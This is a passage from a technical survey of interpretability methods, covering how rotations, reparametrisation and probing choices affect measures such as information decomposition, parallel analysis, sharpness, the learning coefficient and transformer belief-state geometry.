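| The coins after a 45-degree rotation | 1 and 1 bits | 0 and 0 bits | 2 | 0 |

The sources carry one bit about Y in every row, but the information changes from purely synergistic to purely redundant. If the two coins were coordinates of the residual stream in a model with RMSNorm, the rotation could leave every output unchanged. This does not contradict *Shannon observables*, which claims only that the averages do not depend on the choice of PID. But r̄ and v̄ in one set of residual coordinates are not enough to conclude that the model itself computes something synergistically.

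### When rotating a model changes the decision

Karasan tested how much this problem matters in a realistic analysis of language models, which is meant to detect whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The analysis takes the text's hidden states at three depths and finds their leading principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. It then measures how much of the answer's hidden states lies in the space that these components span. A score above a threshold counts as a sign that the evidence is present.

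Parallel analysis determines how many components to keep. It shuffles each coordinate's values across tokens independently, which preserves each coordinate's distribution but breaks the correlations between coordinates. After 50 shuffles, it keeps leading components for as long as each has more variance than the corresponding component in 95% of the shuffled versions.

Karasan applied five function-preserving rotations to each of five models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The texts came from three areas: company filings, scientific papers and Wikipedia-style questions that require several documents. This gave 75 comparisons, each with 100 texts. On test prompts, the rotated models produced the same output tokens as the originals, with only tiny differences in their probabilities.

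In the median comparison, the number of components changed for 79% of the texts, and the decision about whether the evidence was present changed for 26%. Random shuffling could not explain these changes, because repeating the analysis on the four models with RMSNorm, with a new random seed but no rotation, changed the component count for a median of 6% of the texts and none of 1,200 decisions.

The changes behind the 79% figure were mostly small. The median change was two components, and the original count was typically 39. The 26% figure depends on a threshold that Karasan set before the rotation and did not adjust afterward, so a new threshold might have restored some decisions. But no single threshold can correct the rotation's effect on a median of 10% of questions, where it reversed which of two texts scored higher, the one with the evidence or the one without it.

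Two alternative scores used only lengths and inner products of hidden states, which rotations preserve, so rotation changed these scores by less than 0.0000001. They did the task about as well as the original score. The probability that a text with evidence outscores one without was 0.70 and 0.71 for the alternatives and 0.70 for the original (medians across models and areas). Using only the model's probability of the answer did almost as well, at 0.69.

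### Why shuffled data depend on the coordinates

The problem is clearest when the hidden states vary in only one direction. If that direction lies along a single coordinate, shuffling reorders that coordinate's values but doesn't change their variance. The leading component then has as much variance in the shuffled data as in the real data, so parallel analysis keeps no components.

Rotating the data so that the direction becomes (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) keeps the total variance the same but divides it among three coordinates in the proportions 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Shuffling each coordinate separately breaks the correlations between them, so the shuffled data have a weaker leading component. With at least 40 tokens, parallel analysis is guaranteed to keep one component. A rotation that LayerNorm allows turns the first case into the second.

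In the main experiment, Karasan first rescaled every coordinate to have the same variance, which removes this effect but introduces another, because the rescaling depends on the coordinates. Karasan then isolated the effect of shuffling in a separate test without rescaling. The variances of the real components stayed the same up to numerical error, but the number of retained components changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts.

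A cleverer way of shuffling would not help. Karasan proves that no procedure that generates reference data from X alone can meet three requirements at once:

- It preserves the exact distribution of values in every coordinate.
- It behaves consistently under rotation, so that rotating X simply rotates the reference data.
- It changes the covariances between coordinates.

A rotation can turn any direction into a coordinate axis. A procedure that meets the first two requirements must therefore preserve the distribution of values along every direction, not only the original axes. These one-dimensional distributions together determine the whole cloud of points, so the procedure can only reorder the rows, which leaves the covariances unchanged.

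The theorem covers models with RMSNorm because its proof requires every rotation to be available. Researchers can avoid its restriction, for example, by using normally distributed reference data with the same total variance, spread evenly over all directions. Such data behave consistently under rotation but do not preserve the exact distributions. Researchers can also use data from outside X. Shuffling each unit separately, a common control in studies of dependence between units, tests for dependence between those particular units, and the result may not hold in rotated coordinates.

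### Some coordinates are privileged

A network's coordinates are often not arbitrary. Inside an MLP block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation before it generally cannot be undone afterward. For example, a pair of ReLU units turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Researchers call the neuron coordinates privileged for this reason.

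The sources in the digit classifiers of *Shannon observables* are tanh neurons, so in general the only rotations that preserve the network's function are reorderings and sign changes. r̄ and v̄ are invariant under both.

It is less clear whether the residual stream has special coordinates. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, describes an expectation from theory that the stream's individual coordinates should have no special significance, but also notes evidence that complicates this. Training can single out coordinates even when the architecture does not. Adam, a widely used training method, scales each weight's update separately, so rotating a model before training can change what it learns. Special coordinates that arise this way are a property of the trained weights, and one can still rotate them away without changing the model's behaviour.

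The case for neurons is stronger if they are also meaningful units. Many researchers had stopped studying neurons directly because a single neuron often responds to inputs that seem unrelated. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of them. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that this explanation was mostly wrong. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, and about another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

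A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, adds causal evidence. In each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling passages where a neuron fires from random text.

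In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", as in "John the Ripper" and the Gospel of John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Rotating the residual stream does not affect this kind of evidence, because the rotation does not change a neuron's effect on the output words.

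Sparsity varies between models, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. An analysis restricted to these neurons would therefore still have to handle many more sources in a larger model.

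These results make neurons a sensible choice of sources, and a privileged basis rules out rotations, but r̄ and v̄ are still not properties of the function. Suppose that one ReLU unit carries all of a layer's information about a binary label, and that a second unit always outputs zero and has no outgoing weights. Both averages are 1. If the second unit is then given the same incoming weights as the first, r̄ rises to 2 and v̄ falls to 0, but the network's output doesn't change because the second unit still has no outgoing weights. The layer now seems perfectly robust, although losing the first unit would be just as damaging as before.

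Even the sign of an activation can be a convention. In the SwiGLU design used by Qwen models, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which passes through a nonlinear function, and a plain weighted sum. Flipping the sign of both the weighted sum and the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so either of Cammarata's two poles can be called positive.

### Do whole attention heads avoid the problem?

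An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions. A "value" matrix first maps each position's residual stream into a smaller space, and an "output" matrix maps the average back. If we apply an invertible linear map in the smaller space and undo it in the output matrix, the vector that the head adds to the residual stream does not change, so the choice of coordinates inside the head is arbitrary. If we also rotate the residual stream, the added vector rotates with it and keeps its length.

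Treating each head's whole output vector as one source therefore removes most of the difficulty. The mutual information between that vector and a label is invariant under both changes, as are r̄ and v̄ computed across heads and the lengths of head outputs. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used these lengths to identify their "synergistic core", so their results do not depend on residual coordinates, though the results have other weaknesses.

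The boundaries between heads are less well defined, because they depend on each head computing its own attention pattern, the weights it uses to average value vectors. If two heads in the same layer had identical patterns, one could mix their value spaces and divide their joint output between them in many ways without changing the sum. Trained heads are unlikely to match exactly, but if two patterns nearly match, the division between the heads is almost arbitrary.

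A single head can also be too small a unit for the question. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how the language model Pythia-1B matches brackets. Removing all eight heads in its first layer together did far more damage than the summed effects of removing each one alone. Analysing whole heads therefore solves the problem of coordinates, but researchers still have to choose which parts of the network to analyse.

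### Sharpness depends on how the weights are written

One can also measure how the loss responds to changes in the weights, rather than measuring activations. Many researchers have linked a network's accuracy on new data to flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. They usually measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

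Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that these measures have a basic flaw, because they can differ between networks that compute the same function. Suppose the correct output of the earlier network, which multiplies its input by u and then by v, equals the input. For inputs with a mean square of 1, the loss is (uv − 1)². At a minimum, the trace of the Hessian is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 for u = v = 1 and about 200 for u = 10 and v = 0.1. The second network is about fifty times sharper by this measure, but it computes the same function as the first and must therefore be equally accurate on new data.

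In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) distinguish a reparametrisation, which describes the same weights in new coordinates, from a symmetry, which moves to different weights that give the same function. They solve the problem of reparametrisation by keeping track of the metric G, which specifies how to measure distances between weights, and replacing the Hessian H with G⁻¹H.

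For example, the loss w² has a second derivative of 2. In terms of ψ = 10w, the loss is ψ²/100 and its second derivative is 0.02. But a step of 1 in ψ is a step of 0.1 in w, so the metric changes from 1 to 0.1² = 0.01, and dividing the second derivative by the metric gives 2 again. Dividing by the metric in this way preserves the trace, determinant and eigenvalues under any change of notation. Kristiadi and colleagues leave symmetries to future work. Moving from u = v = 1 to u = 10 and v = 0.1 is a symmetry, and it still raises the trace from 4 to 200 under the ordinary metric.

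### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures the volume of good weights instead of the steepness of the loss. Consider all weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε approaches zero, their volume shrinks roughly as

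V(ε) ≈ ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

up to a constant factor. The multiplicity m matters less, because the logarithm changes slowly.

With two weights, the loss w₁² + w₂² is below ε on a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂² arises when a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then w₂, and the correct output is always zero. This loss is zero along both axes, so the weights where it is below ε form a cross. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 4√ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

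| ε | Area where w₁² + w₂² < ε | Area where w₁²w₂² < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Each hundredfold reduction in ε divides the first area by 100. The first such reduction divides the second area by about 6 and the next by about 7, and with further reductions this factor slowly approaches 10, the square root of 100. The rate at which the second area shrinks can't be determined from the Hessian at the origin, because every second derivative of w₁²w₂² is zero there.

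The coefficient λ is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to pick out the low-loss region when the permitted loss is halved, since picking out a region with a fraction V of the total volume takes log₂(1/V) bits. If the loss rises quadratically in all d weight directions, each direction contributes 1/2 and λ = d/2. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance contributes 1/4, and a direction in which the loss does not change contributes nothing.

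A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can stretch or shrink volumes, but near a given point the factor stays between two positive constants, so the exponent λ does not change. For example, doubling w₁ turns the disc into an ellipse with twice the area at every ε, and λ is still 1. The learning coefficient is therefore invariant under reordering, rescaling and rotation. In the sharpness example, λ is 1/2 both at u = v = 1 and at u = 10, v = 0.1.

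The local learning coefficient, λ, depends on how a network implements its function as well as on the function itself, so it is not invariant under every function-preserving change. Suppose that a linear unit computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ from two independent inputs with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the network outputs a times this sum. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is a²(b₁² + b₂²). Near a = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, the loss is about b₁² + b₂², so λ = 1. Near a = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, it is about a², so λ = 1/2. Both networks output zero for every input, but no smooth change of coordinates turns the loss near one into the loss near the other.

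### Estimates in language models

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a language model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the standard estimator,

λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where L is the average loss on n examples, w* is the trained weights, and β is a setting known as the inverse temperature. The expectation is over weights w drawn at random near w*, with a probability proportional to

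exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

The samples favour weights with low loss, and a larger γ keeps them closer to w*. In practice, the samples come from gradient descent with added noise.

The term with γ measures ordinary distance between weights, so it reintroduces the dependence on coordinates that λ avoids. If the loss is approximately quadratic, each direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × sμ / (1 + sμ)

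to the estimate, where s = nβ/γ. The two networks with u = v = 1 and with u = 10 and v = 0.1 each have one constrained direction, with curvatures of 4 and about 200. At s = 0.25 the estimates are 0.25 and 0.49. At s = 100 they are 0.499 and 0.500, close to the true value of 0.5 in both cases. The estimate becomes invariant only when s is large enough for every constrained direction.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) repeated the estimate for an identically trained model, varying only these sampler settings. The estimate had a log-linear relationship with γ. The paper concludes that estimates are comparable only if the settings stay the same, and that they are hard to compare with exact theoretical values. Steps that are too small are also a problem, because the samples may barely move, which makes the estimate close to zero.

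The problem is worse in large models. Researchers have applied the estimator to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but Ji and colleagues found that the usual settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The samples therefore came from outside the region around the trained weights. Making γ large enough to keep them within that region left them almost independent of the loss.

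Ji and colleagues therefore accepted only samples that preserved the predictions. They studied all 144 of the model's attention heads and MLP blocks at 154 checkpoints during training. The estimates kept growing between s = 10⁴ and s = 10⁶, roughly as s to the power 0.6, because the curvatures formed a continuum without a clear gap between constrained and free directions. At s = 10⁴, the leading correction to the quadratic approximation was only about 0.03% of the estimate, so the estimate was almost exactly a count of directions with curvature above some cutoff. That count depends on the coordinates, and Ji and colleagues list their use of fixed coordinates as a limitation. The invariance of λ holds in a limit that these measurements did not reach.

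Even so, when Ji and colleagues removed components at the end of training, those with higher estimates tended to matter more. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing it. Much of this was a trend across the whole model, since replacing each component's own effect with the median effect of all components gave a correlation of 0.50.

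Ji and colleagues found a simpler quantity that was much more closely related to the effect of removing a component. They scaled the component's whole output slightly up or down and measured how sharply the predictions changed. This curvature does not depend on how the component's weights are written, and changes in it had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removal. Once they controlled for this curvature, total curvature had almost no association with that effect. The high correlation partly follows from the method, because reducing an output by 5% is a mild form of removing it.

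## Sufficient statistics and the states of a predicted process

Reordering, rescaling and rotating a layer's units preserve every distinction between inputs. A sufficient statistic is a summary that discards some of these distinctions but keeps all the information the data contain about a chosen quantity.

Suppose we flip a coin three times to learn its unknown bias θ, the probability of heads. A sequence with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)³⁻ᵏ, which depends on the sequence only through k. Once we know k, all sequences with that many heads are equally likely whatever the bias, so the order of heads and tails gives no further information about θ.

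In general, a summary T(X) of data X is sufficient for θ if the distribution of X given T(X) does not depend on θ. Equivalently, the data processing inequality becomes an equality,

I(θ;T(X)) = I(θ;X),

whatever probabilities we give the values of θ beforehand. If θ is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4, the full sequence of three flips carries 0.446 bits about which it is, and so does the number of heads. The first flip alone carries only 0.189 bits. The count is not a re-encoding, because it reduces eight sequences to four values. For a fair coin, its entropy is 1.81 bits, compared with 3 bits for the sequence.

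Sufficiency depends on the model as well as the question. If each flip tended to repeat the previous one to an unknown degree, the count would no longer be enough, because the number of repeats would also matter. The full data are always sufficient, so the useful summary is usually the minimal one, which we can compute from any other sufficient statistic.

### Chentsov's theorem

For a family of distributions p(x;θ), the Fisher metric gives a step from θ to θ + dθ the squared length F(θ) dθ², where

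F(θ) = Σ p(x;θ) (d ln p(x;θ)/dθ)².

For n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the Fisher information is F(θ) = n/(θ(1 − θ)). The full sequence and the count of heads give the same value, because their probabilities differ only by a factor, the number of sequences with k heads, which does not depend on θ and disappears when we differentiate the logarithm. The Fisher metric measures how easily we can use data to tell two distributions apart. Moving θ from 0.98 to 0.99 covers about four times the distance of moving it from 0.50 to 0.51.

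*Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) states a theorem, proved by the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov, that the Fisher metric is the only Riemannian metric, up to a constant factor, that is defined on all models with finitely many outcomes and unchanged by every sufficient statistic. A Riemannian metric gives the squared length of a small step by a quadratic formula, as Pythagoras's theorem does in the plane. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) notes that Chentsov considered only distributions in which every outcome has a positive probability.

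A language model's output meets this condition because its last step, the softmax, gives every token a positive probability. If we want to measure how far a small change in the model moves its output distribution, and want the answer to stay the same under every sufficient summary of the outcomes, the theorem leaves only the Fisher metric. It also makes the choice among many divergences, which compare two distributions, unimportant for small changes. *Geometric approach to quantum statistical inference* (2020) explains that every member of a large family of divergences reduces to the Fisher metric for nearby distributions, up to a constant factor.

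The theorem is much less informative about a network's interior. The network that multiplies its input by u and then by v computes the same function at u = v = 1 as at u = 10 and v = 0.1. Moving between these settings with uv fixed at 1 changes no output, so the path has zero Fisher length. The Fisher metric therefore cannot distinguish two implementations of the same function, although the learning coefficient sometimes can. The theorem also does not single out a distance between activation vectors, because they are not probability distributions, and it does not determine which prompts to average over.

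Its premise is also open to question. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* suggests that requiring invariance under all sufficient statistics is arguably too strong for exponential families, which include the softmax distributions, and that invariance under their standard, "canonical" sufficient statistics would be more natural.

### Causal states

For a sequence, the data are the past observations, and the quantity of interest is the entire future. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability. The causal state is therefore the minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future. Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of the physics of complex systems, describes a process by its causal states and the transitions between them.

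Three quantities summarise such a process. The entropy rate h is the uncertainty about the next symbol given the whole past. The excess entropy E is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. The statistical complexity C is the entropy of the causal state, which is the amount of information about the past that an ideal predictor must store.

In the golden mean process, a 0 never follows another 0, and after a 1 the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the last symbol affects the future, so there are two causal states, "free" after a 1 and "forced" after a 0. The process moves from free to forced half the time and always returns at the next step, so it spends 2/3 of its time in the free state and 1/3 in the forced state. The next symbol has one bit of uncertainty in the free state and none in the forced state. This gives

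h = 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits

C = H(2/3, 1/3) = 0.918 bits.

Because the last symbol contains everything relevant to the future, the excess entropy equals the mutual information between neighbouring symbols. This is the entropy of one symbol minus the entropy rate, 0.9183 − 0.6667, or about 0.252 bits.

An ideal predictor stores 0.918 bits, although the past and future share only 0.252. *Computational Mechanics*, a founding paper of the field by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, proves that E cannot exceed C. The difference, called crypticity, is the uncertainty about the current state that remains for someone who sees only the future. If the golden mean process next produces a 0, it must have been in the free state. If it produces a 1, which happens 2/3 of the time, the two states are equally likely. The crypticity is therefore 2/3 of a bit.

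*Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2009) contrasts this with the Even process, in which 1s come in blocks of even length. This process also has two states, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and has the same entropy rate. But its current state can be determined from its future output, because the number of 1s before the next 0 is even in one state and odd in the other. Its excess entropy therefore equals the entropy of its states, 0.918 bits.

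| Quantity | Golden mean | Even process | Keeps its value under | Can change under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate, h | 0.667 bits | 0.667 bits | Relabelling symbols, changing the generating model, reversing time | Merging two symbols |
| Excess entropy, E | 0.252 bits | 0.918 bits | Relabelling symbols, changing the generating model, reversing time | Merging two symbols |
| Statistical complexity, C | 0.918 bits | 0.918 bits | Relabelling symbols, changing the generating model | Merging two symbols, reversing time |

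"Changing the generating model" means replacing one mechanism with another that produces sequences with the same probabilities. *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* notes that the entropy rate of the observed symbols stays the same when we redescribe the process by its causal states. The entropy rate of a model's internal states can change. Statistical complexity, the entropy of the causal states, is invariant because it is a minimum. *Divergent Predictive States* (2021) explains that causal states have the lowest entropy of any states that, together with the next symbol, determine the next state. A model whose current state and next symbol don't determine its next state can generate the same process with fewer states.

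### Belief states

A hidden Markov model generates symbols while moving at random between hidden states. An observer who knows the model but sees only the symbols can maintain a belief, a probability for each hidden state. If the row vector η holds the current belief and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, Bayes' rule gives the new belief after seeing x:

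η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of x. The belief is a sufficient statistic of the past for the future.

The Mess3 process, a standard test case, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. In the usual version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each other state with probability 0.05. It then emits the token of the state it has reached with probability 0.85, and each other token with probability 0.075. The belief starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and if the second is B, it becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Since the three numbers always add up to 1, we can plot each belief as a point in a triangle, or simplex. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal.

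Two pasts may give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens, so a predictor that treats them as the same will eventually make worse predictions. A recurrent network carries a single state forward, and Shalizi and Crutchfield's results imply that if the network predicts optimally, this state must contain everything in the past that is relevant to the future. The results apply less directly to transformers, because a transformer can attend to earlier tokens.

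Requiring the hidden states to contain this information is also a weak condition, because a language model's hidden states generally determine the whole prompt even before training. A more informative hypothesis is that a limited decoder, such as a linear map, can extract the belief from them.

### The 2024 experiment

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested that hypothesis. They trained a small transformer on Mess3, ran it on all possible inputs and recorded the residual stream, which had 64 dimensions. They then used linear regression to find the map

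b ≈ Wa + c

from activations a to the correct beliefs b. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce the detailed fit. A map fitted on 20% of the data worked almost as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so it could not produce a fractal from arbitrary activations.

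However, a test on Mess3 cannot separate beliefs from next-token predictions. The probability of each next token is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the corresponding state, so the beliefs are a linear function of the correct output probabilities. Any network that predicts accurately must therefore produce numbers equivalent to the beliefs.

A second process, RRXOR, gives a stronger test. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, and an observer has to work out where each group of three begins. It has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network therefore also retained information about tokens beyond the next one. The regression recovered the beliefs only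 when it used all the layers together, which also gave it more coordinates to fit with.

The linear form is an empirical finding that the theory does not guarantee. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. They also acknowledge that they showed the network represents beliefs but did not test whether it updates them by Bayes' rule.

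### Which geometry is invariant?

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process, but every past has a canonical representation that is the same for all of them, namely the conditional probabilities of all possible futures. The beliefs of a minimal model match this representation up to a linear map. The distances and angles in the belief triangle may therefore differ between minimal models, but a regression that allows any affine map will fit the beliefs of each equally well.

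*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), by Paul Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Adam Shai, studies processes whose minimal description uses the mathematics of quantum states, or of a still more general kind of state, and needs far fewer dimensions than an ordinary hidden Markov model. Neither the data nor the computer is physically quantum. Transformers and two kinds of recurrent network all learned the lower-dimensional geometry, which supports the claim that the geometry comes from the process and not from the choice of generator.

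*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to data with several sources. If each training sequence comes from a single source, an optimal predictor also has to infer which source that is. Its predictions therefore improve as the context grows, which is a simple form of in-context learning.

A joint belief about a world with many parts can need many dimensions. Five independent processes with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, so a joint belief about them needs 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need only 10 in total. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five such processes. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. The theory predicted 10 for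 separate beliefs and 135 for a joint belief. The activations also represented the processes in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens at random, which made the beliefs about different processes depend on each other. Keeping the beliefs separate now lost predictive information, but the networks still reduced to about 10 dimensions early in training. With heavy noise, they later used more dimensions. This suggests a bias toward factored representations, at least early in training. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent pattern. The dimension count is invariant under rotation but not under stretching, because a direction along which activations vary little contributes little to the count, however much information it carries.

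### Does the geometry reveal how the network computes?

The entropy rate, excess entropy, statistical complexity and belief geometry all follow from the probabilities of the data. Their values would be the same whether the predictor was a lookup table of optimal predictions or a network that updates beliefs step by step. Finding the beliefs in a network therefore shows that the network has captured something about the process, but many mechanisms could have produced them.

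Sometimes a probe can recover the beliefs from a network that has not been trained. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on processes with four hidden states. When the tokens gave clear evidence about the state, a linear probe recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.925. But the remaining divergence from the correct beliefs was 0.029 for the trained network, 0.032 for an untrained one and 0.027 for a probe that saw only the last four tokens. Shai and colleagues, however, found that the fit to Mess3 improved during training. The value of probing for beliefs evidently depends on the process and on the precision required, so comparisons with an untrained network and with the recent tokens are essential.

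A model that relies only on recent tokens can also appear to update beliefs. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on a single three-state process. It attended mainly to recent tokens, and its output weights nearly matched those of an optimal linear predictor based on the last eight. Processes like the Even process would be a stricter test of belief updating, because no finite window of tokens is always enough to predict them optimally, whereas one token is enough for the golden mean process.

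Even with unlimited training, a network may not converge on the ideal beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps. The errors in their predictions and in their decoded beliefs fell together, roughly as power laws. But in a run of 100 million steps, the error in the decoded beliefs eventually rose, then began to level off. A finite transformer cannot represent the Bayesian beliefs exactly, so it may settle on a nearby representation that it can produce.

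The data can still help explain a mechanism when combined with facts about the architecture. In Bayesian updating, each belief depends on the one before it, whereas attention combines the contributions of earlier tokens in parallel. *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025), from the organisation where Shai and Riechers work, presents this tension as the starting point for *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025).

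Piotrowski and colleagues derived what one layer of attention could compute if each earlier token had to contribute separately. The result is the belief before any tokens, π, plus a correction for each token:

π + Σₛ [P(current state | token at position s) − π].

For Mess3, if the probability of moving to each other state is x, the correction from a token n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. Attention weights should decay at the same rate, so with x = 0.15, each extra step back should multiply the weight by 0.55. The weights in trained networks followed this pattern closely, and the vectors that attention moved between positions had nearly the predicted form. After the attention layer, the activations formed a different fractal from the beliefs. The MLP then warped this fractal into the belief geometry, but the theory does not derive how.

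The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail when x is above 1/3. The factor 1 − 3x is then negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign. A single head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights are never negative. Networks with one head did perform worse for these values of x, and adding a second head fixed the problem. This is much stronger evidence about mechanism than a regression onto the beliefs, although it comes from very small networks and one family of processes.

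Knowing a network's mechanism also matters for predicting its behaviour on new inputs. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that analysing the ideal predictor does not show how a network will generalise to sequences held out from training. This generalisation depends partly on which states the network represents as similar.

### Does a linear fit show use?

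Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, returned to the Mess3 transformer from the 2024 experiment. They fitted the same kind of linear map, then moved the activations along the map's directions and checked whether the predictions changed to match the new beliefs. They compared this fitting method with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and with a method that selects directions by the effects of interventions.

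| Method | Error in decoded beliefs | Error after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions chosen by intervention | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression decoded the beliefs best, but moving the activations along its directions had almost no effect on the network's output. The reason is visible in the weight that regression gives to each principal component of the activations:

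weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero, so a direction with a tiny variance can get a huge weight. In this network, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the squared weight.

Such directions are a drawback of affine invariance. Multiplying a coordinate by a billion does not change the fit of an unpenalised linear map, so the map can rely on variations far too small to affect later computation. Testing on new data may not reveal the problem. On held-out Mess3 sequences, ordinary regression still decoded the beliefs about ten times more accurately than ridge regression.

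This result weakens the original evidence but supports part of its conclusion. Ridge regression and the intervention method found similar planes, and moving the activations within either plane changed the predictions largely as the theory required, so the network does use something close to the beliefs. But the maps that steer it produce a visibly distorted triangle, so the nearly perfect fractal does not accurately represent what the network uses. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its effect under intervention, so a better decoding score could not have replaced the intervention test.

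The same problem appeared in the language model Llama-2-7B. Ordinary regression could decode people's birth years, but steering along the direction it found was no better than leaving the model alone. Steering along the direction found by ridge regression roughly halved the error. Dai and colleagues likewise found information in the early layers of pretrained language models that later computation did not use.

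### When nobody knows the process

In these experiments on small transformers, the researchers defined the generating process, so they could calculate the correct beliefs. Nobody can do this for natural language. One can always describe text as the output of a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states, but that description gives no usable target for a probe. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that the full belief simplex for language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

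Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, generated text from a process with one known part. A language model wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed at random, moving only to a neighbour. Jerpelea knew how each direction affected the next-token probabilities, and so could calculate the ideal belief about which direction was active. A smaller transformer then learned from the text alone.

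A linear probe recovered these beliefs from the smaller model with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. The R² was 0.41 for a control model trained on text that jumped between the same directions without a ring. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the traces of each direction in the text. Only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the model had also learned how the directions follow one another. As expected under this explanation, the difference disappeared in passages before the first change of direction.

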